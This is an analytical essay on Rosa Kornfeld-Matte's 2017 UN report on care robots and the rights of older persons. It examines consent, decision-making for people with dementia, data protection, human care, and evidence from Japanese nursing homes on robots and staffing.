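# Rosa Kornfeld-Matte's 2017 recommendations on care robots and the rights of older persons

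## The mandate and the gap in the law, 2014 to 2017

In July 2017, Rosa Kornfeld-Matte reported to the United Nations Human Rights Council on how assistive technology, robots, artificial intelligence and automation in the care of older persons affect their human rights. Assistive technology is any product that helps a person function or live independently, from a hearing aid to a robot. Kornfeld-Matte was then the Council's Independent Expert on the rights of older persons, an unpaid specialist whom the Council appoints to report on a subject and whose recommendations do not bind states. The 18-page *Report of the Independent Expert on the enjoyment of all human rights* (Kornfeld-Matte, 2017) argues that machines can help older people live on their own terms, but only if governments attend to consent, data, access and human contact.

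Kornfeld-Matte's background was in social gerontology and public administration. According to the UN Open-ended Working Group on Ageing's *Panellists' Bio* (2016), she worked for 22 years at the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile, where she founded the programme on older people, and she headed Chile's National Service of Ageing, where she designed and carried out the national ageing policy. The UN Human Rights Council created the post of Independent Expert in September 2013 and appointed her in May 2014, and she served until May 2020. In *UN Human Rights Council appoints Independent Expert on older people's rights*, Bridget Sleap of the charity HelpAge International called the post the first international UN mechanism dedicated to the human rights of older people.

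### What an Independent Expert can do

Independent Experts are not UN staff, which is meant to underline their independence (ISHR, *A Practical Guide to the UN Special Procedures*, 2025). The UN Human Rights Council's resolution *The human rights of older persons* (2016) renewed Kornfeld-Matte's mandate for three years and listed her tasks. She could assess how states apply existing standards, gather information on violations, advise governments, and make recommendations to the Council. The resolution "requests" governments to cooperate with her, which leaves them free not to. She could visit a country only at its government's invitation, and she could write to a state about a reported abuse (UPR Info, *UPR and Special Procedures*). She could not order a ministry to change a rule or fine a manufacturer.

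Her dealings with Singapore in the autumn of 2016 illustrate how this works in practice. Singapore had invited her, and it co-sponsored the resolution renewing her mandate, which the Council adopted on 29 September, the last day of her visit. A few days later the UN human rights office (OHCHR) issued a news release, *Life remains a struggle for too many old Singaporeans* (2016), in which she praised the government's commitment but said she was puzzled that in so rich a country many older people on low incomes depended on their social networks for much of their livelihood. On 4 October Singapore's diplomats in Geneva protested that the release was incomplete and inaccurate, in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Response to OHCHR news release on the visit to Singapore* (2016). They also promised to study her recommendations carefully, but Singapore was not obliged to do more.

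### Rights and needs

Kornfeld-Matte asks governments to take a human rights-based approach to technology. This means treating support as a right that states have a duty to fulfil, and building participation, equality and accountability into technology from design to use.

On the rights-based view of old age, the state owes a woman of 85 support, she takes part in choosing it and may refuse it, and somebody is accountable if it harms her. On a view that starts from disease and lost function, a doctor or care agency measures what she can no longer do and supplies what it thinks she needs, budget permitting. Both approaches may put the same lifting robot in her bedroom, but they differ in who decides and in what she can do if she is denied support.

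Kornfeld-Matte (2015), in *Report of the Independent Expert on the enjoyment of all human rights*, a study of autonomy and care, had already called for this change of view. She defined autonomy as the right to determine one's own rules and preferences, including the legal capacity to act on one's decisions. She separated it from independence, which means managing without help, or at least without help that puts others in charge. An autonomous person may need a great deal of help but still makes the decisions. A robot that dresses someone can therefore make that person more independent but less autonomous if somebody else has set the time.

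For people with dementia or extreme frailty, she recommended helping them reach and express their own decisions (supported decision-making) rather than having someone else decide for them (substitute decision-making). She relied on the committee that monitors the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (the Disability Convention). The committee holds that if real effort fails to establish what a person wants, decisions must rest on the best interpretation of their will and preferences, not on a judgment about their best interests. She did not follow this entirely, since in her 2015 report she recommended that states consider older persons' "best interests" alongside their will and preferences.

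In the same report, she said that help from families and communities cannot substitute for the state's obligations, a principle she later applied to machines. She said little about technology in 2015 beyond internet access, digital training and products adapted to older users.

### From the 2016 findings to Singapore

A year later, in *Report of the Independent Expert on the enjoyment of all human rights*, Kornfeld-Matte (2016) examined whether the existing international instruments were enough. She drew on two questionnaires. One, on good practice, received 74 replies, 40 of them from states. The other received 103 replies and covered the Madrid International Plan of Action on Ageing, a policy document from a 2002 UN assembly. Most of the states that answered the second questionnaire had national plans on ageing. As she acknowledged, the replies could not show whether the Madrid Plan had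 caused any of this. The states were also describing their own performance.

Her negative finding is better supported, because it concerns what the Madrid Plan is. The plan is not a human rights instrument, approaches ageing mainly as a matter of development, and was not designed to close every gap in legal protection. In summing up her findings in the 2017 report, she went further and concluded that the existing international legal framework is not enough to secure older persons' rights, however well states implement it.

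In her 2016 report, Kornfeld-Matte therefore urged states to consider a dedicated convention. She wrote of "unanimity" about the need for stronger protection, which somewhat overstated the agreement. In a footnote to the same paragraph, she noted that when the General Assembly asked in 2012 for the main elements of such a treaty, 54 states voted in favour, 5 voted against and 118 abstained.

Robots received a passing mention in 2016, in a list with smart homes and driverless vehicles. They became prominent with the Singapore visit. Before Kornfeld-Matte left, OHCHR's *UN expert to assess human rights situation of older persons in Singapore* (2016) quoted her as keen to learn about the country's investment in care technology. At Changi General Hospital she toured a centre for assistive and robotics technology. Her account of the visit, *Report of the Independent Expert on the enjoyment of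 all human rights* (Kornfeld-Matte, 2017), is separate from the July 2017 report but has the same main title. In it she wrote of "impressive opportunities" and insisted that human contact is a fundamental aspect of care. She left open who is accountable for an autonomous care robot, what happens to the data, whether care is a service that someone delivers or carries values of its own, and how societies can avoid turning older persons into objects. She takes up all of these questions in the July report.

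Singapore's rules on proxy decisions, as Kornfeld-Matte recorded them, fit poorly with her 2015 position. Under the country's Mental Capacity Act, a court may appoint a proxy to decide in a person's best interests, and Singapore had entered a reservation to the Disability Convention's requirement that states regularly review such decisions. She made no recommendation on either the proxies or the reservation, though such a proxy might well be the one to consent to a robot on behalf of someone with dementia.

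### Care robots and the demand for them

In paragraph 15, Kornfeld-Matte sorts care robots by use without explicitly defining them. They monitor an older person's behaviour and health, help that person or a caregiver with daily tasks, or provide social interaction. A machine that does any of these things would therefore count as a care robot, including one that watches for falls, one that lifts people out of bed, and PARO, a robot seal used in therapy. These categories do not depend on how much the machine decides for itself. In her conclusions, she distinguishes the many robots then in use that followed a preprogrammed script from emerging ones that could determine whether, when and how to carry out a task.

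In two paragraphs, Kornfeld-Matte explains why she expects more care robots. Populations are ageing, and many people eventually need support to keep their autonomy. Care workers and money are short, so formal help is becoming harder to get, especially at home. Developing countries increasingly face the same problem as western ones. Technology therefore looks like a cheap and efficient answer. Machines can bring meals and medicines, which frees staff for the parts of care that need a human being. As machines improve, they also take on medical and caregiving tasks, and she argues that they need only do better than the average human for authority to pass to them.

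The demographic half of this argument is well supported. According to her 2016 report, there were 900 million older persons, two thirds of them in developing countries, and there would be nearly 2 billion by 2050. In Singapore, one resident in eight was 65 or older in 2015, and one in four was expected to be by 2030. The economic half has less support. She does not compare the cost of a robot with that of a care worker, and she gives no evidence that employers use the freed hours for conversation and company rather than to cut staff. She does warn later in the report that robots for lifting, carrying or cleaning might reduce people's contact with other humans.

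### What the law said about assistive technology

Judging by paragraphs 16 to 24 of Kornfeld-Matte's survey, an older woman who asked her government in 2017 for a device that would let her stay at home could cite little law in support unless she had a disability.

The two general human rights covenants, one on civil and political rights and one on economic, social and cultural rights, do not specifically mention a right to assistive technology, and neither do the UN Principles for Older Persons. The committee that interprets the second covenant came close to recognizing such a right in 1994, when it treated assistive devices as part of the right to an adequate standard of living, but it did so in a comment on persons with disabilities. In its comment on older persons a year later, it wrote about adapting homes and left out devices. Under the UN Principles, older persons should be able to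 live at home for as long as possible. Kornfeld-Matte points out that this leaves considerable room to decide when home support is no longer enough.

Regional texts do not fill the gap. The Inter-American Convention on older persons provides for home care and adapted living environments but does not mention assistive technology. A 2014 Council of Europe recommendation favours care in the community, but assumes that under certain conditions older people may have to move into residential care against their will.

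Kornfeld-Matte relies most on the Disability Convention. Its article 19 recognises an equal right to live independently and be part of the community. Article 20 obliges states to take effective measures for personal mobility, including by making assistive technology easier to obtain. Article 4 requires them to promote the availability of such technology, with priority for affordable kinds, to undertake research, and to give persons with disabilities accessible information. She also takes from articles 2 and 9 the principle of universal design, under which technology must be accessible to everyone on an equal basis.

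In a draft comment on article 19, the Convention's own committee had written that persons with disabilities should keep control of their daily schedule and routine as well as their place of residence, and that involuntary placement and treatment are incompatible with the Convention. It had not addressed whether anyone may impose a robot on a person. Kornfeld-Matte concludes that nobody may, since this would violate the principle of autonomy. Her inference is fair, because a machine that decides when someone gets up controls part of that person's daily routine. But a government could object that this was her own inference from a draft.

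The larger difficulty is that the Convention protects persons with disabilities, and many older persons have no disability. In *Interview of María Soledad Cisternas Reyes and Rosa Kornfeld-Matte* (2023), Kornfeld-Matte said that walking or eating more slowly than others should not necessarily count as a disability, and that the treaty does not cover older people without one. Cisternas Reyes, a former chair of the Convention's committee, agreed that older persons and persons with disabilities are overlapping but legally distinct groups. According to Kornfeld-Matte, some European governments asked why older persons needed a convention when others already existed.

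Those governments are partly right about care robots. Someone who cannot get out of bed without a machine will usually count as a person with a disability, so articles 4 and 20 already apply to her. But the Convention does not cover a healthy 85-year-old whose children or insurer want sensors in her flat because of her age. She needs protection from technology more than access to it, so a duty to make devices affordable does not help her.

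Kornfeld-Matte makes a different complaint about the Madrid Plan. The Plan recommends assistive technology because it can prevent disability in old age and save money. She objects that this "seems" to be a medical model. She wants states to provide support because people have rights to independence and to an adequate standard of living, and because they cannot take a full and equal part in society without it. The reason matters because a ministry that buys devices to save money can stop buying them when the savings end. She is right to say only "seems", because by her own summary the Plan also covers distance learning, which has little to do with medicine, and a year earlier she had credited it with an approach in line with human rights principles.

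Kornfeld-Matte concludes that existing frameworks leave unexplored the full potential of support that would let older persons keep living where they choose, and that they do not mention assistive technology in residential homes. AGE Platform Europe, a network of older people's organisations, put this under the heading "Existing legal frameworks are insufficient" in its summary, *Assistive technologies and robots*. Her own conclusion is more cautious, stating that the new machines "may require a review" of the rules.

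### How the report is laid out

After the survey Kornfeld-Matte takes the rights one at a time, under ten headings.

| Heading | Paragraphs | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and automation | 25–39 | Consent, refusal, and who gives the robot its orders |
| Dignity and human rights | 40–48 | Whether machines demean people or replace human care |
| Informational self-determination | 49–56 | A person's authority to decide who may know, keep and use facts about their life; data minimisation, or collecting and keeping no more than the purpose needs |
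| Equality and non-discrimination | 57–64 | Age limits, cost and biased algorithms |
| Liberty and security | 65–68 | Tracking devices in place of locked doors |
| Participation in social and public life | 69–74 | A say in design and policy; loss of human contact |
| Adequate standard of living | 75–78 | Supply and affordability |
| Health | 79–81 | Remote care as an addition to ordinary care |
| Abuse, maltreatment and violence | 82–84 | Detecting abuse, and neglect through overreliance |
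| Safety and physical integrity | 85–86 | Malfunction and cyberattack |

The first three headings cover 32 of the 62 paragraphs. Safety gets two, which is too few for machines that work beside frail people in their homes.

The conclusions and recommendations run from paragraph 87 to paragraph 102. The first five paragraphs mostly restate the analysis. The rest set no deadlines. In them, Kornfeld-Matte addresses mostly states, and occasionally UN bodies, on access, design, participation, training and monitoring. She also asks for informed consent, meaning agreement given freely and in advance by a person who understands the risks and benefits. Her other request is for human rights impact assessments, which study how a product or policy would affect people's rights, early enough to prevent harm.

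## The 2017 recommendations on consent, data and control

Article 25 of the Disability Convention gives persons with disabilities a right to free and informed consent in health care. Kornfeld-Matte extends that right to older people in general and to technological support of any kind, including robots. In paragraphs 29 to 34 and 96 she builds a rule with six parts:

1. Every older person, with or without a cognitive impairment, receives simple and accurate information beforehand, so that she understands the risks and does not overestimate the benefits.
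2. She gives specific consent before each intervention, after proper consultation and free of undue influence.
3. Nobody else may consent on her behalf.
4. She has a viable alternative to the machine, since otherwise she has no real choice.
5. She may change her mind and opt out at any time.
6. Nobody takes the technology away without her consent.

The fourth part costs the most. If a town replaces its evening home help with a robot and then asks residents whether they agree to it, those who refuse are left with no evening help. Kornfeld-Matte therefore also recommends that states keep traditional care available for people who prefer it.

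Kornfeld-Matte bans removing a robot without consent because people may become attached to robots that look or behave like humans. But she makes no exception for robots that have become dangerous or that their makers no longer support, and the ban cannot work in those cases. She also doesn't define "every intervention", so it is unclear whether a woman whom a robot lifts out of bed each morning must consent once, at installation, or every morning. Elsewhere she writes that a robot that moves or feeds people without consulting them may offend their dignity, which suggests every morning. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) supports that reading, arguing that agreement in home care is rarely a single event because cognition changes, staff rotate and relatives visit. The paper recommends simple ways to pause a device or limit what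 it senses, so that people can opt out for an hour or for good.

### When a person cannot choose

The ban on consent by others is hardest to apply to someone with severe dementia. Kornfeld-Matte says that people need different levels of support to reach a decision, and that those with severe cognitive difficulties need "particular safeguards", but she does not list them. She also does not repeat the ban in her recommendations, where she says only that the user's informed consent is paramount.

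Her position follows the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities' *General comment No. 1* (2014), which interprets the Disability Convention's article on legal capacity. The committee separates legal capacity, the power to hold rights and make decisions that count in law, from mental capacity, a person's skill at making decisions. Losing mental capacity never justifies removing a person's legal capacity. States must abolish guardianship rather than run it alongside supported decision-making, and they may not let a substitute consent to health care. Support can mean a trusted friend, plain language, unusual forms of communication, or instructions the person wrote earlier. Relying on the "best interpretation" of the person's will and preferences is only a last resort.

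In 2014 the committee defined substitute decision-making by three features: the person loses legal capacity, even for one decision; someone else can appoint the decision-maker, even against the person's will; and the decision-maker follows the person's supposed objective best interests. In January 2018 the committee issued a correction, *General comment No. 1* (2018), that changed the "and" joining these features to "or". If a court appoints a daughter over her father's objection and she follows his known wishes, the arrangement counts as substitute decision-making only under the corrected definition. The correction, issued six months after Kornfeld-Matte reported, thus left relatives fewer ways to decide on a person's behalf.

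Many psychiatrists and lawyers think the committee went too far. De Sabbata (2020), in *Dementia, Treatment Decisions, and the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons*, reviews their objections as they apply to medical treatment. One is that some people in a coma or the last stage of dementia cannot communicate, so somebody else has to decide. Another, from Dawson, is that the committee never explains when reconstructing a person's wishes stops being support and becomes substitution, which matters most if the person left no clear views. De Sabbata replies that the older system makes mistakes too. A person's abilities may vary from day to day, someone who seems incapable may express clear wishes in a quieter room, and guardians often do not know what the person would have wanted.

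This is a good reply for early and middle dementia, but it does not address the last stage. At that stage, someone else still makes the "best interpretation", although they must ask whether the person with dementia would have wanted the robot rather than whether it would do her good. Taken literally, Kornfeld-Matte's ban rules out even this. Nobody could give a robot that might bring comfort to a man who can no longer express any choice, or take away one he already had.

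Hung, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical considerations in the use of social robots for supporting mental health*, describe a similar case. In their studies in Canadian care homes, 36 residents took part in sessions with Lovot, a companion robot on wheels, and ten residents with dementia in sessions with PARO, a robot seal. One resident, whom they call Mr. Lee, had advanced dementia, could not sign a consent form and had no relative to sign for him. A care aide noticed that he smiled and leaned forward when others played with the robot, and argued for including him. During the sessions, staff and researchers watched for signs of discomfort, such as turning away. Watching a resident's reactions is a sensible way to find out whether he enjoys a robot, but a smile cannot show that he agrees to Lovot's cameras, microphones and face recognition.

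Other researchers accept consent from relatives or legal representatives. In *Long-term care residents and staff perspectives on PARO using video-reflexive ethnography (VRE)*, family members signed the initial consent for residents with dementia who could not sign it themselves. In *Systematic Hydration Rounds Versus a Socially Assistive Robot to Promote Fluid Intake*, a Spanish trial of a robot that encourages residents to drink, legal representatives signed where necessary. Ethics committees approved both studies. If Kornfeld-Matte's ban applied to research, it would have excluded those residents from the studies.

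One possible compromise would let an agent act for a person who has lost capacity. According to *Support for decision-making guidance in England*, the legal scholar Bartlett considers this inconsistent with the committee's reading but arguably within the spirit of the Convention. Critics answer that any test of capacity tends to push complex decisions back to substitute decision-makers. For care robots, the compromise still looks better than a flat ban, provided the agent must follow the person's known wishes and stop when the person shows distress.

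### A bracelet instead of a locked door

Care homes have long used locked doors and sedatives to stop people with dementia from wandering into danger. Kornfeld-Matte notes that electronic bracelets and satellite tracking are increasingly replacing these methods. She also credits the bracelets with helping people with cognitive impairments to travel alone and letting residents of shared homes move to more private spaces.

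A care home might propose a bracelet for a man with dementia who likes to walk at night. The same model might be used in either of two ways. It could tell a nurse where he is so that she can join him on his walk, which would make him freer than he was behind a locked door. It could also lock the front door whenever he approaches, which would leave him as confined as before and benefit only the other residents.

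On detention, Kornfeld-Matte cites the view of the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities that the right to liberty is absolute. Many national laws allow carers to confine people with impairments whom they consider dangerous to themselves or others, which the committee calls discriminatory and arbitrary. Her wording leaves unclear whether she counts tracking itself as a deprivation of liberty, or only the doors and sedatives. Under her clearer practical test, the device should help the man exercise his rights and he should keep control over it. If he dislikes it or feels overly restricted, the home must offer something else. His daughter's agreement would not settle the matter, because the committee also treats detention in an institution as arbitrary when someone else has consented on the person's behalf.

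Kornfeld-Matte's alternatives include multisensory environments, augmented reality and support escorts. Only an escort would let him walk around the block, but that requires a member of staff in the middle of the night, which is probably the expense the home hoped to avoid. She does not say what the home should do if he refuses both the bracelet and the escort and heads for a main road.

### Whose orders the robot follows

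Kornfeld-Matte begins her analysis with the Three Laws of Robotics, which the science fiction author Isaac Asimov formulated in 1942. Under the first, a robot may not injure a human being or allow one to come to harm through inaction. Under the second, it must obey human beings unless that would break the first.

Kornfeld-Matte writes that when a caregiver and an older person give a robot conflicting instructions, safeguards must ensure that the robot respects the older person's choice and does not coerce them into following the caregiver's orders. For example, if a nurse tells a robot to give an 80-year-old woman her blood pressure tablet and she refuses it, the robot should respect her refusal. A robot following Asimov's laws would have to press the tablet on her if going without it would harm her.

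Kornfeld-Matte adds that nobody should penalise the woman for refusing, and warns that a system may report such behaviour to caregivers, health professionals or even insurers. She is wise not to forbid all reports, because a doctor who does not know about the missed tablets might prescribe a stronger dose. Her rules on data suggest a solution in which the woman decides in advance who will learn of a missed dose, and can include the doctor but not the insurer.

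The reverse case, in which a woman forgets that she took her tablet and asks the robot for another, is missing. A robot that always respected her choice would hand it over. A limit on dangerous doses would fit Kornfeld-Matte's principle that older persons keep the same decision-making powers as other adults, since a pharmacist would refuse a dangerous dose to a customer of any age.

She also argues that people should never delegate decisions with "legal effects" to a machine. She gives no examples, but signing a care contract or giving up a tenancy would presumably count. Most of what a care robot does, such as waking someone, serving dinner and issuing reminders, has no legal effect. These tasks fall under her broader principle that robots must not take over an older person's decision-making. A machine may answer questions and set out options, much as a human supporter would. She thinks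 suggesting an activity can easily become steering someone into it, especially when software guesses what a person with communication difficulties wants. An older person whose robot has learned that she eats at six must still be able to eat at eight because a friend has dropped in.

### What a fall detector may keep

Care robots can collect data about a person's health, beliefs and sexual habits, and about friends and relatives who visit. Kornfeld-Matte wants consent from everyone whose data a machine gathers. She adopts the idea of informational self-determination from Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, and includes in it the rights to correct records, have them erased, and control what happens to one's reputation after death. She also notes that robots can help protect privacy, since some people would rather be bathed by a robot than by a stranger.

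Two of her examples together show how the safeguards would work. She asks whether a system that detects falls may also collect data on the user's habits, and she observes that records of a person's routine may reveal early signs of Alzheimer's disease. Suppose a woman agrees to a sensor that detects falls and alerts her son. If it also stores all her movements for a year, software might detect that she now wanders around the flat at night and flag possible dementia.

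Her consent to the alarm does not cover diagnosis. Under Kornfeld-Matte's recommendations, the company would have to ask her specifically about diagnosis before collecting data for that purpose. Someone would also have to prepare her for the result, particularly if she had no visible symptoms. Without that second consent, data minimisation means the company should not keep the year of movement data. A woman who refuses may lose the chance of early intervention, which Kornfeld-Matte accepts may be critical, but Kornfeld-Matte weighs this against the risk of stigma if others misuse the knowledge. Focus groups in *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) worried that data from elderly care centres might reach insurance companies.

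Kornfeld-Matte presents these limits as existing law. She attributes data minimisation and the ban on using data for a new purpose without consent to article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. But article 17 prohibits arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy, family, home and correspondence, and does not mention data. *General Comment 16* (1988), an interpretation of the article by the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, covers data more fully but supports some of her safeguards better than others.

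| Safeguard in the 2017 report | Support in General Comment 16 |
|---|---|
| The law regulates data held by companies as well as by the state | Full |
| People can learn what data others hold on them, and why | Full, for data in automatic files |
| People can have data corrected or erased | Only if the data are wrong or someone collected or processed them unlawfully |
| No use beyond the purpose to which the person agreed | Partial: no use for purposes incompatible with the Covenant |
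| No more data than the purpose needs | No general rule; public authorities may ask only for what is essential to society's interests |
| No storage for longer than necessary | None |

Article 17 can still support an argument for data minimisation. The UN Human Rights Committee holds that even lawful interference with privacy must be reasonable in the circumstances, and storing a year of someone's movements to detect a fall is hard to call reasonable. But a manufacturer could dispute this, and Kornfeld-Matte writes as though the treaty had settled the question.

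### Data minimisation and machines that learn

Kornfeld-Matte concedes that robots and artificial intelligence "by definition" need vast amounts of data. She maintains that data minimisation still offers essential guidance on what to store, for how long, and whether to make it anonymous, but she does not explain how to reconcile this principle with the need for so much data. Limiting data to what the purpose needs is a weak safeguard if the manufacturer chooses the purpose. A machine sold to detect falls needs very little data, while one sold as a companion that knows its owner could need data on almost every part of that person's life.

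Her concession is also too generous, because a robot with a narrow task can sense a great deal while storing almost no data. The robot in the Spanish hydration trial had a camera and a microphone, but it stored no audio or video and used its sensors only to navigate in real time. It recorded only the residents' daily fluid intake, which was entered by hand.

Designers of more sociable robots see less room for this. For *Balancing personalization and privacy*, Mannheim, Edan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 developers and researchers who work on robots for older people. The interviewees named 41 types of data that the robots use and described the robots as capable of "collecting everything". Older people had no say in how the robots managed their data and could only accept or decline the whole robot. But the interviewees considered user control essential, along with stored personal data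 that let a robot recognise its user. The study is better evidence of what choices the robots offer than of how older people feel about them, because it draws on interviews with the makers. These robots fall well short of Kornfeld-Matte's standard, which is that people who have agreed to monitoring should control what data a device gathers, how others use the data and who receives it.

When the Human Rights Council debated her report in September 2017, Austria asked how to reconcile such technologies with the right to privacy. According to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Holds Interactive Dialogue*, Kornfeld-Matte replied that states must adjust their legal frameworks to recognise the danger that robotics posed to older persons' sovereignty and privacy. She also called for a well-informed debate with older people and said nothing should change without their consent. The summary records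 no specific legal reform in her answer, which relied mainly on consent.

### How well people understand what they agree to

Some recent evidence suggests that older people and their families mind surveillance less than Kornfeld-Matte does. In *Social robot design preferences as reported by stakeholders* (2026), Green, Dao and colleagues analysed 116 online questionnaires from 2023: 11 from people with dementia, 90 from informal carers (relatives and friends), 11 from professional carers and four from care providers. All groups accepted that a robot might store data to personalise its behaviour. People with dementia and informal carers stressed consent, but many put safety ahead of privacy. One person with dementia wanted audio and video recordings to detect abuse, and one informal carer wanted checks on paid staff, which Kornfeld-Matte rules out as a violation of workers' privacy.

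Only about 9 per cent of the informal carers who gave their views had any experience of social robots. By contrast, people in elder care settings in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) put privacy ahead of personalised conversation, because they feared data breaches and did not trust the robot's abilities.

Permissive answers may also reflect how little people know about a device. In *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns*, Cuadra, Sabie and colleagues (2026) studied five New Yorkers aged 62 to 85 who lived alone and had used an Amazon smart speaker with a screen for at least five weeks. They asked the participants to sort cards that paired a type of data with a recipient, such as a doctor or an Amazon employee, into appropriate and inappropriate. None of the five knew who had access to their data. One 85-year-old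 woman said she did not care who found out what she was saying or doing, but then rejected most of the combinations on the cards. All five approved of sending answers to a health questionnaire to their doctor, and none approved of sending them to Amazon.

Five people with smart speakers cannot represent everyone who might live with a robot. But a robot that moves, watches and listens is harder to understand than a speaker, so the problem is unlikely to be smaller with robots. The participants also found the sorting exhausting, although it covered only a small part of the possible uses of their data. One called it "worse than going to school". Cuadra and colleagues conclude that giving users full control over every choice is impractical, and that devices should protect privacy by default.

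## The 2017 recommendations on human care, access, participation and monitoring

Kornfeld-Matte states that assistive technology "cannot substitute for human care". She describes care as both an attitude of concern for a person and the work of looking after them, and says that such care confers value on the person who receives it. By this definition, a machine that washes and feeds someone without any concern for them provides only part of care. She also calls human touch a necessity for well-being, and warns that people whose care comes mainly from machines may lose self-esteem, control over their lives and even their sense of identity.

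Kornfeld-Matte's definition of care would rule out replacing human carers with robots, however capable the robots became. Her warning about isolation depends on evidence, and would be weaker if a robot kept people happy. She relies more on the warning. She says that how far to rely on a machine depends on the context, the task and the individual. In her conclusions, she expects robots to end up "performing actual care", which her own definition hardly allows.

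Kornfeld-Matte worries that once a robot is in the house, carers may come less often and pay less attention when they do, which she regards as a form of neglect. She insists that states still owe older people support after robots are introduced. She also says that carers should not use technology to distract older people so that the carers can take a break, and that a health service offering remote check-ups should not charge more for seeing a doctor in person.

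### Who prefers a robot

In paragraph 89, Kornfeld-Matte writes that there "may be a preference for robots over humans in home care", because robots are stronger and might also give emotional support. This is in tension with her claim about human care, and her sources for the preference are weak. She cites a 2013 Georgia Tech press release, *How Would You Like Your Assistant*, about a study of nurses and other healthcare providers. More than half of them said they would prefer a robot to a human if offered an assistant. But they thought humans were better at bathing, dressing and feeding patients. The release also mentions earlier research in which older people preferred a robot for cleaning the kitchen and doing laundry, but not for help getting dressed.

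The newspaper article she cites on emotional support mostly goes against her view. In *The Home Care Revolution*, Smith (2013) wrote that robots might be "less than welcome" in place of human health aides. The only passage that supports Kornfeld-Matte's view is a remark by Larry Polivka, a researcher on ageing, that a robot "might not be that bad as an emotional companion". Her footnote also links to the website of PARO, the robot seal.

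Later research suggests that preferences depend on the task. For *Robotic Technology in the Care of Older Persons* (2025), Wangmo, Tian and colleagues surveyed 1,211 adults in Switzerland by telephone in 2023. Respondents accepted robots for chores, phone calls and information more readily than as companions that listen and talk. Fewer than a quarter were 65 or older, so the survey is better evidence of what the public would accept than of what older people want.

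Individuals also differ about the same task. One older woman interviewed for *Does Humanness Matter?* would rather be bathed by a robot than by a succession of different caregivers. The relatives in *Attitudes of Arab Family Caregivers in Israel Toward Robot-Delivered Care* unanimously opposed robots for every care task. This variation fits Kornfeld-Matte's rule that the older person should choose. It does not support a general preference for robots, and a ministry would be misusing paragraph 89 if it cited it to justify replacing home helps.

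### Scarce labour and the division of tasks

Several governments discussed human care when the Human Rights Council debated the report on 11 and 12 September 2017. According to UN Geneva, Sierra Leone said that nothing could effectively replace human touch and companionship, and Viet Nam wanted machines to complement human care. The United States, which had supported assistive technology since 1998, said that technology did not relieve governments of their responsibility towards older people.

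Kornfeld-Matte replied that the human hand would always be better than robotics, but that if labour was scarce, "choices must be made". As in the report, she gave routine tasks to machines and left touch and tenderness to people. She said that machines in some hospitals in Singapore already handed out food and medicine. On the second day, according to UN Geneva (2017), she added that the role of robots was to support the family. The UK government took a similar view in its statement, *Human Rights Council 36* (2017), welcoming technology that would let human contact focus on "the most meaningful activities".

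Giving routine tasks to robots is a problem because those tasks bring people together, as Kornfeld-Matte's warning about lifting and cleaning robots implies. An aide who lifts a woman out of bed also touches her, asks how she slept and notices if she winces. If a robot does the lifting, a person still has to come to provide the tenderness. For a man who lives alone, the person who brings lunch may be the only visitor of the day.

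Care workers are also scarce partly because the work pays so little. Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026), in *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, report that care workers in Japan earned an average of 965 yen an hour in 2017, about 7 per cent more than the average minimum wage of 902 yen. The government regulates what nursing homes charge, which limits what they can pay. Fetterolf, Elder and colleagues (2025), in *Technology & the Dynamics of Care for Older People*, describe a similar contradiction in the United States, where technology looks like an appealing answer to care needs while care workers remain underpaid and marginalised. Kornfeld-Matte takes the shortage as given in her reply to the Council and does not mention higher pay as an option.

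### Robots and staff in Japanese nursing homes

The best evidence on whether robots free staff for human contact comes from Japan. For *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (2025), Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston surveyed nursing homes there in early 2020 and again in 2022. Homes that adopted more robots employed more people and kept them longer. In a summary for the Cato Institute, they report that the average home had 7.7 monitoring robots in 2020, and that doubling the number was associated with about 1.2 more caregivers or nurses. Residents had fewer bed sores and staff restrained them less often. As robots did a larger share of certain tasks, care workers put more effort into what the economists call "human touch" tasks.

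This is close to what Kornfeld-Matte hoped for, except that robots for helping residents move about were associated with more falls. But the results are correlations, and a well-run home may buy robots and also treat its residents well without the robots causing the good treatment.

Eggleston and colleagues, an overlapping team, tried to get around this problem with a 2017 survey of 857 nursing homes, 26 per cent of which had a robot. From 2015, Japan's prefectures could use central funds to subsidise care robots, typically paying half the price up to 100,000 yen (about $1,000). Some prefectures planned many more subsidised robots per nursing home than others, so homes there were more likely to buy a robot for a reason unrelated to how well they were managed. Economists call this kind of outside influence an instrumental variable, and they use it to separate the effect of buying a robot from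 the effect of the kind of home that buys one.

By this method, adopting robots raised the number of care workers by 28 per cent and of nurses by 39 per cent. Managers were also less likely to report problems keeping staff. The journal *Health Affairs Review* published the study in August 2026, according to Stanford University's *How robots are easing Japan's elder care worker shortage* (2026).

The size of these effects is less certain than their direction. In a simple comparison, staffing differs by only 3 to 8 per cent between homes with and without robots. Eggleston and colleagues suggest that this understates the benefit because homes that struggle to hire are more likely to buy robots. That is plausible, but the larger figures are right only if the subsidies affected staffing solely through robots. The money came from a fund that prefectures also used for other improvements to long-term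 care. The team controlled for subsidies to recruit workers and improve facilities, which reduces this concern but does not remove it.

All of the growth was in non-regular staff, who often work part-time and have fewer benefits. The number of non-regular care workers roughly doubled, from an average of about 12 per home. The survey did not record hours, so it is unclear whether residents received more care. Some homes may have replaced one full-time worker with two part-timers.

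So robots do not seem to have reduced the number of workers in these homes, but neither study measured how much time residents spent with people. In a Japanese government survey that Eggleston and colleagues cite, 32 per cent of workers who had used monitoring robots said that the robots reduced the number of visits to residents' rooms. Fewer visits may let residents sleep at night, but during the day they may mean the loss of contact that Kornfeld-Matte feared. More part-time workers could also mean more unfamiliar people helping residents bathe, which the woman in *Does Humanness Matter?* disliked.

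Research in other settings is less encouraging. Eggleston and colleagues cite reviews by Persson and colleagues and by Trainum and colleagues, which report that robots also create work because staff must deal with technical faults, maintain the machines and help residents use them. Few studies have found that robots consistently reduce the workload. The Japanese homes were also all non-profit, and an owner who could keep the savings would have more reason to cut staff. Above all, Kornfeld-Matte expects the demand for robots to affect home care in particular. Evidence from nursing homes is of little help there, because residents can call a nurse if a robot fails, while someone living alone may have nobody to call.

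### Who gets the technology and who pays

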